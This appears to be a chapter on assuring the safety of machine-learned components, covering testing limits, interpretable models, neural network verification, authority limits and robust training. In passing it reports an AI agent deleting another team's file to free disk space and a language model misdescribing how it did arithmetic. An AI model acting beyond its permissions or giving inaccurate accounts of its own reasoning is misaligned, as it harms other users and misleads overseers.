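After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the rate is at most about 0.3%. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing all $n$ trials without a failure. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

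For the most critical systems, engineers may allow one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show by testing alone that a system meets this limit, they would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand. For a lorry on a motorway, Dietterich takes one death in 100 million hours as the acceptable risk. Testing to that standard would still require 300 million hours, or 34 years for a thousand lorries.

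In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

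That is the best case, because it assumes that no deaths occur. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths over some 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before the cars go on sale, test-driving alone cannot demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths.

Less severe outcomes are much easier to test for. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Lowering the confidence level to 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, would also reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, and its successor, Waymo, has driven far more since.

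All these figures assume independent trials. A thousand trips along the same dry motorway are closer to one trial repeated than to a thousand independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines testing without this assumption. An assessor needs more failure-free tests after failures, and still more if the failures were consecutive.

The problem is older than self-driving cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but such systems were so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten.

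Some engineers hoped to get around this by fixing bugs, plotting how the failure rate fell, and extrapolating to the rate after the last fix. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

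Butler and Finelli also rejected having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Multiplying the versions' failure rates only works if they fail independently, as with the three safety valves. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

The paper finds one exception, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 months. An emergency shutdown system might qualify, but a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second doesn't.

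Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion, that some systems need to be so reliable that no practical amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence in them. A short calculation shows why a clean record is such weak evidence. Suppose an assessor initially treats every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the assessor's opinion about the rate has the density $t e^{-\lambda t}$, and the chance of another $t$ hours without a failure is

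$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$$

So a clean year supports only even odds on another clean year.

For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes supplement testing with other evidence, such as a proof that the code meets its specification. The National Academies point out that large learned models have to be verified by testing, because they have no written specification and proof methods do not scale to large networks. The limits of testing therefore matter more for learned components than they did for the software of 1993.

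### Using evidence from before the test

The strongest reply to these calculations is that engineers usually have evidence of a car's safety besides its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes Strigini as saying that the RAND conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used Bayesian statistics to assess safety from test results. In this approach, an assessor states a prior, which is how likely various failure rates seem before the test, and revises it in light of the results. When failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that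 a self-driving car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

If nobody dies in the test, that prior has two possibilities. Either the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, or it is very slightly worse, which is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 on the safe car and wants 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. A record without deaths has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the record has to multiply them by 171. This takes 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

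Nearly all of the reduction in road testing comes from the 90% figure, so the assessor needs good reasons for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a fairly simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could provide those reasons, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. If so, a company that wants to do less road testing must first do some safety engineering around the learned component.

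With the conservative method, however, no number of miles without a death can justify a claim that the car is safer than the target in the prior. The method also requires far more miles once people die. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers, and 43 people die during the test. A classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with the 90% prior.

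### What happens after an update

So far we have assumed that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers usually update self-driving cars while testing continues. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, list software updates, retraining and new hardware among the changes that make earlier evidence less relevant. In their view, assessors tend either to reuse all the old evidence or to discard it all, and both are mistakes.

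Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car would need after an update if it had already driven the 69 million miles required of its first version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed. This is because the assessor started with a strong belief that the first version met its target, but has only a weaker belief that the second is no worse than the first.

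Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need more than ten months to drive even the 19 million miles. If the developers release a new version every month, each version will be replaced before the cars finish testing it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues considered a milder change, moving the same car and software from winter to summer driving. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet a thousand failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every software version needs some testing on the road.

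Records from earlier operation may also lack the detail an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets a car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and fails twice in each way. If the log gives only the total of four failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. They show that conclusions from such records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

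A better log is hard to produce because someone has to decide which interventions were necessary. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, they have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention.

### Task success and dangerous failure

Developers of robots that use machine learning usually publish success rates instead. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that controls robots from camera images and instructions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented it as the company's most capable model of this type. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the length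 of the trial.

This is a good result for a humanoid on a working production line. The model's success rate varied a lot on other tasks. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks.

If the factory robot made 100 picks an hour, an illustrative figure, it would fail about four times an hour. That is four billion times the rate of one failure per billion hours, but the two rates count different things. A failed pick is seldom a dangerous failure. Usually the robot has dropped or misplaced a bracket. It would be dangerous if the arm hit a worker, and the success rate doesn't show how often that might happen.

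The amount of evidence behind the two kinds of claim is also very different. The table uses the $3/n$ rule throughout.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free record | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4% of picks fail | 75 picks | Under an hour at 100 picks an hour |
| No more injuries per mile than US drivers in 2013 | 4 million miles | About two months for 100 cars |
| No more deaths per mile than US drivers in 2013 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
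| At most one death in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 34 years for 1,000 lorries |
| At most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340 years for 1,000 units |

The strictest of these targets applies to the whole system, so the learned model does not have to meet it alone. Suppose the robot's arm moves towards a person once in 1,000 hours, and a separate device that stops the arm fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the two fail independently, the arm will hit someone about once in 10 million hours. The makers would need 30 million hours without an accident to support that rate directly. They would need roughly 3,000 hours with the robot and 30,000 tests of the stopping device to check the two parts separately, which a factory could do.

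The reduction in testing depends on the components failing independently, which Butler and Finelli thought nobody could demonstrate for several versions of a program. Independence is easier to argue for with a learned model and a mechanical stop, provided the stop doesn't rely on the same camera as the model.

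## Experiments and proofs on inherently safe models

Testing takes far too long to rule out rare, deadly failures, so engineers would like to find a model's faults by reading it, or to prove that it has no faults of a certain kind. Both methods have produced results, mostly on problems much smaller than finding pedestrians in camera images.

### Models that people can read

Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that a complex model can get high accuracy from a pattern in its training data and then fail when that pattern disappears. They recommend that developers leave out inputs that do not cause the outcome and use models people can read, so that someone can notice and delete a strange rule. They don't count a complex model as readable if its explanations were added afterwards.

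The best-known evidence comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

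The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home too.

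In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer type of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and described each with 46 features such as age, temperature and blood pressure. With $p$ for the probability of death, the model has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

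Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows a doctor how one feature raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers pairs of features, and the model used only ten pairs. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but an expert could fix this by deleting or redrawing the asthma term. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive treatment was the cause here too, but had not confirmed it.

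This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous pattern, but weaker evidence that it will reveal every one. Caruana and colleagues already knew about the problem with asthma when they looked. The researchers of the 1990s also had readable models, but had not recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain.

The pneumonia case also shows a weakness in the advice to keep only causal inputs. Asthma does affect a patient's chance of dying, so a developer who followed the advice would have kept it. Deleting it would not fully solve the problem either, because the model would then treat a patient with asthma like an otherwise identical patient without it, and untreated asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Other inputs can also carry the same information as a deleted one. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for approving loans in rural India, where surnames strongly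 indicate religion and caste. They warn that leaving out the surname does not ensure fair decisions, because other inputs may be correlated with it.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unrepaired model suits health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and patients with asthma do well under that care. The same model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

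Varshney and Alemzadeh's own example is the model for predicting resignations at IBM. They insisted on a method that produces written rules, and the rules showed that a few of the best predictors came from contracts that required employees of companies IBM had bought to stay for a fixed period. The pattern would not hold in future, so the developers had good reason to remove it. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't report how much worse the predictions would have become if nobody had noticed it.

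### Shortcuts in image models

Image models also learn patterns of this kind, but nobody can find them by reading a list of rules. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated background snow as critical evidence of a bear. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A test set drawn from the same collection of photographs will not reveal it, because the bears there are standing in snow too.

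Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. When they chose the most misleading background for each object, models got up to 87.5% of the images wrong. More accurate models depended less on the background. This supports the view that capability brings some safety, although misleading backgrounds still caused many errors.

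### The price in accuracy

Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that readable models may be less accurate by standard measures. Caruana and colleagues tested this on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each score below is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died (or returned) than to one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

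| Model | Readable | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (one weight per feature) | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Curves for single features | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves plus pairs of features | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The best readable model came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on the larger task. The table omits the 1990s neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they would have been close to the best readable model.

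In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that the conflict between accuracy and readability is largely a myth when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or the number of previous arrests. She also objects to explaining a complex model afterwards, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary.

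The table supports Rudin's claim for medical records. But readable models get harder to check as they grow. The model for the larger task had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that contributed most to each of three patients' risk. This helps a doctor understand one prediction, but nobody is likely to check 4,000 curves for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma. The problem is worse for camera images, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car that used readable models for safety.

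More recent research tries to interpret deep networks after training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with units that are easier to interpret, then traced how those units led to an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

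In that example, the model's explanation clearly differs from the rule it uses. The tracing method is more trustworthy than the model's own account, but it gave researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also describes the substitute model, which can differ from the original. Such tools can help developers find faults in a deep network, but they don't turn it into the kind of readable model that Varshney and Alemzadeh wanted.

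### How a solver proves something about a network

Formal verification avoids the need to understand a network. Engineers write down a property, made up of a condition on the inputs and a requirement on the outputs. For example, if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn. A program called a solver then looks for an input that meets the condition but breaks the requirement. If it finds one, the engineers have a counterexample, which they can check by running the network. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the condition, including those nobody would have tested.

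The difficulty comes from the simple units inside the network. A common type, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their solver on a network with two such units:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can produce at most 1, so a quick estimate shows only that $y$ is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second unit gives zero and $y$ equals $x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit gives zero and $y$ equals $-x$, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows a value above 1.5, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.8, the solver would find a counterexample such as $x = 0.9$.

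Two units give two cases here, but 300 units could give 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. To reduce the work, Katz and colleagues' solver assigned trial values to the units, repaired inconsistent ones, and split a unit into two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

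### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

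The team checked ten properties, some of them on many networks, for a total of 171 checks. The solver proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. For example, it proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

All but one of the counterexamples concerned the same property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Thirty-five networks broke this rule, but their behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because they were designed to favour their previous advice, so the property itself was wrong. The remaining counterexample was a real fault, a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also revealed, and the plan was to retrain the network.

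The proofs concerned one piece of advice at a time, whereas a collision depends on many pieces in sequence and on how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022) included the motion in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards to see whether the networks could have led the aircraft there. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and another aircraft that flies straight ahead.

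The search usually found a starting position from which the networks led to a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the network turned it back in. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a modified system that rounds its inputs before running the networks, and only for parts of the speed range. One proof covered an aircraft flying at about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, and another covered a single pair of speeds, about 220 km/h for the aircraft and 200 km/h for the one it had to avoid. The system was meant to work from 110 km/h upwards. They found a near-collision in the original system at about 1,060 km/h.

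Random simulation found some of these problems. On average, 17 in every 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same height ended in a near-collision. But none of the 150 million such encounters involved speeds as extreme as those in some cases that Bak and Tran's method found.

ACAS Xu illustrates the difference between a reliable component and a safe system. Although the 130 proofs were useful, the aircraft could still collide.

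### What solvers could handle in 2026

Solvers have improved a great deal since 2017. Researchers have held an annual competition since 2020. The main track of the latest one had 3,373 problems in 24 groups (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from 16 groups in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. For one of the ACAS Xu properties, the 2017 solver needed an average of 2.7 hours per network, while the 2026 competition allowed about two minutes.

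AI has also begun to help researchers build solvers faster. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create Vibecheck in two months. The tool placed second and solved 3,108 problems.

The 94% depends heavily on which problems people submitted. A deliberately simple tool, entered for comparison, solved 46%. The problems also tend to ask for less as the networks get bigger:

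| Network | Parameters | What the solver has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Models of small control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Whether a safety guarantee holds from every state in the permitted range |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Whether the advice is right throughout a range of encounters |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Whether the label stays the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre |
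| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Whether the label stays the same when selected pixels change slightly |

Only 18 of the 3,373 problems used the network with 138 million parameters, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about networks of that size. The networks with the strongest safety properties in the table have a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs.

Solvers also make mistakes. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

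### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

A proof needs a precise statement to prove. Engineers could write one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities like distance and speed, so they could define "near" in feet. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness, and the National Academies make the same point about a car in an image.

Most image problems in the competition avoid this difficulty by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. The solver then checks whether the network still gives that label when the photograph is changed slightly. A proof covers only that photograph and slightly changed versions of it, not a pedestrian in a different pose on a different street. If the original label was wrong, the proof shows that the network gives the same wrong answer for every version covered.

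One group of problems comes closer to a real specification. Each problem joins two networks. The first draws a picture of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, using four more numbers to vary the surroundings, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the estimated distance is close to the requested one, so it doesn't require defining a vehicle in terms of pixels. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. However, the proof covers only pictures the first network can draw. That network is also a learned component, and there is no proof that its pictures match what a camera would record.

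In 2020 Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues judged specification, transparency and formal verification far from ready for self-driving cars. Of the three, verification has since progressed the most and specification the least. In a later survey, Mohseni and colleagues suggest dividing a learned component into smaller ones with simpler tasks. This should help where the smaller tasks involve measurable quantities, such as distance, but one of the components still has to recognise pedestrians.

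### Limiting what the component can do

Readable models and proofs offer less protection than taking the hydrogen out of an airship, which eliminates the hazard of a hydrogen fire. Reading the pneumonia model exposed a few dangerous patterns but may have missed others. Proofs about ACAS Xu ruled out some bad advice, but not collisions. Both methods are well worth using because they remove faults from a component, but the hazard remains if any serious fault is left.

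A closer equivalent of removing the hydrogen is to limit how much harm the component can do when it is wrong. The simplest example is limiting a car's speed. Suppose the car's detector recognises a child only when the child is 10 metres ahead, and the car starts braking half a second later at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h the car stops after about 9 metres, but at 50 km/h it hits the child at 44 km/h. If the detector misses the child completely, a car at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it would have at 50 km/h. The lower speed reduces the harm whether the detector failed because of darkness, a shortcut learned in training or something nobody has thought of.

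A robot arm with a motor too weak to injure anyone is like the string trimmer that has no blade. The software equivalent of limiting force is limiting authority, meaning what the component has permission to do. The AI agent that deleted another team's file to free up disk space could not have done so if it had only had permission to delete its own team's files.

A hospital could also have limited the pneumonia model's authority by letting it add patients to those doctors had already decided to admit, but never remove any. Then neither the asthma pattern nor any similar pattern that nobody had noticed could have caused a patient to be sent home. But the project aimed to save money by admitting fewer patients, which a model with this limit could not have done. Limits on a component often reduce the benefit that people wanted from it.

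A limit meant to improve safety can also create a new hazard, just as chlorofluorocarbons replaced toxic refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer. Many of the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow aircraft that could not get out of the way of a fast one, so a low speed limit would have made ACAS Xu more dangerous.

A weak motor cannot exceed its maximum force, but a speed limiter can fail, so it controls the hazard without removing it. Still, the limiter's requirement, "never faster than 30 km/h", fits in one sentence, like the rule for the pressure valve. Engineers can build the limiter without machine learning and check it by conventional methods, which they cannot do for the detector.

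## Experiments on safety reserves for learned models

A low speed limit reduces the harm a car does when its detector is wrong, whereas a safety reserve is meant to keep a system working when conditions are worse than its designers expected. Extra strength can help a bridge withstand problems as different as heavier traffic and a design error, because such problems tend to raise the load or weaken the structure.

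For a learned model, the closest counterpart to a load in tonnes is the difference between the data it receives in use and the data it was trained on. In use, there may be more night driving, older patients, a dirtier lens, or an attacker who alters the image. These differences have no common unit, and a model may work in heavy rain but fail on a slightly rotated image. Developers therefore have to decide which differences the reserve should cover.

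### Factors and margins for a model

Varshney and Alemzadeh write $\theta$ for whatever the developer doesn't know about the data, such as how common each class is or how many labels are wrong. $R(h,\theta)$ is the expected loss of a model $h$ for a given $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the expected loss of the best model for someone who knew $\theta$. The developer then looks for a model that keeps one of these two quantities small:

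$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta \left[R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\right]$$

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a pedestrian detector will operate mainly by day, in rain or at night. The table gives invented figures for how many pedestrians it misses per 1,000.

| Conditions | Best possible | Detector A | Detector B |
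|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Rain | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Night | 40 | 44 | 60 |
| Largest ratio to the best possible | | 3 | 1.5 |
| Largest difference from the best possible | | 4 | 20 |

B is better by the ratio, but A is better by the difference. For pedestrians the difference seems the better guide, because it measures how many more people a detector misses. Ordinary training could easily lead to B. If 90% of the training images show clear days and the rest are split evenly between rain and night, B misses an average of 6.5 pedestrians per 1,000, compared with 8.2 for A.

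A simpler method leaves out $R^*$ and minimises the worst-case risk itself. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example in which this goes wrong. One quantity is always 0.1, and another is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The developer must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 without knowing which quantity will turn up, and the loss is the average squared error. The worst-case loss is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so a developer using the simpler method would choose 0.6. But both worst cases come from the coin flip, where no prediction can bring the loss below 0.25. Predicting 0.3 is at most 0.03 worse than the alternative, whereas predicting 0.6 can be 0.21 worse. They also describe a case in which minimising worst-case risk arguably makes the better choice, so neither method is always right.

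All these methods require a list of possible values of $\theta$. In Agarwal and Zhang's theory, situations from the training distribution can become more or less common, but new ones cannot appear. If a situation can become up to $B$ times as common as in training, their general bound on the extra error from having only $n$ examples grows with $B/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping that bound the same while allowing for a tenfold increase takes about a hundred times as many examples as allowing for none.

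Mohseni and colleagues define the safety margin as the gap between a model's performance in training and in the open world. This measure can mislead, because a detector that misses 30% of pedestrians in both settings has a gap of zero, although it is useless. A practical advantage is that measuring the gap doesn't require knowing $R^*$. But the gap can be measured only once the model is in use, as happened with a sepsis-warning model that lost accuracy in new hospitals.

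### A reserve between groups of people

Varshney and Alemzadeh also propose a safety factor between groups. They adapt the four-fifths rule, a rough test for discrimination in American hiring. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply, for example, it should hire at least 40% of the women. In their version, the expected harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else:

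$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{protected group}]}{\mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{everyone else}]} \le \frac{5}{4}$$

The printed formula adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. Taken literally, it would allow each member of a group that makes up 10% of the population to suffer about 11 times as much harm as other people. It is presumably meant to use the averages above.

A limit on the ratio of harm rates between groups can be much stricter than the four-fifths test, which compares approval rates. A lender that approves 90% of one group's applications and 72% of another's passes the four-fifths test. But it rejects 10% of the first group and 28% of the second, so if rejection is the harm, the second group's rate is 2.8 times the first's. A lender could also meet the ratio limit by rejecting more people from the better-off group, which would make nobody safer. The ratio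 limit is therefore more useful together with a limit on the level of harm.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can apply the worst-case idea by dividing the training data into groups and minimising the average loss on the worst-performing group. Here $\theta$ is the mix of groups the model will meet, and the worst mix consists entirely of that group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three tasks in which a shortcut usually works. In one, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

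At first the method helped on the bird task but hardly at all on the other two. Once a large network has memorised its training examples, almost no loss is left to reduce in any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training before the network had memorised everything. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training run to the end.

| Task | Ordinary training: average accuracy | Ordinary training: worst group | Group training: average accuracy | Group training: worst group |
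|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate (agreement, contradiction or neither) | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The reserve lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points and raised the worst group's accuracy by 12 to 47 points. On the bird task, a strong penalty on large parameters worked almost as well as stopping early and lowered average accuracy by less than a point. The reserve is worthwhile wherever mistakes on the rare group are dangerous.

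The method assumes that developers know which groups matter and can label every training example with its group. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models to test the effect of different groupings. Some groupings gave worse results than ordinary training. The team based its design on a real case in which a model for diagnosing chest X-rays worked better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that men and women had these in different proportions. Balancing the test images for drains and wires made the model perform equally well for both sexes.

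Even when the groups are chosen correctly, the make-up of each group may change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group shifted.

Results outside these standard tasks are mixed. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that group training raised the worst group's accuracy from 8% to 56% in a test on the Adult dataset of census records, where the mix of education levels differed between training and use. But *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which giving some training examples more weight was no better than ordinary training on most real datasets.

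### Training against small changes to an image

Adversarial training protects against an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image. The standard test allows the attacker to change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people often cannot see. Writing $\delta$ for the change, the developer looks for the model that solves

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_j| \le 8/255 \text{ for all } j} L(h(X+\delta),Y)\right]$$

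At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the change to an image that most increases the model's loss, and the model then learns from the altered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a typical step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. "Robust accuracy" is the share of images that a model still gets right under a standard set of attacks.

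| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 record | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that researchers had not raised robust accuracy much above 70%, and little has changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model first. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

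More computing power is unlikely to close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million synthetic images and estimated that reaching human performance with the same methods would take 25,000 of the fastest chips about 3,000 years. They estimated human performance at only about 90%, because some of the attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

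Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the robust accuracies are also upper bounds, because a stronger attack may exist. One model on the leaderboard scored 71.28% under the standard attacks but 64.20% once researchers added attacks designed for a related model.

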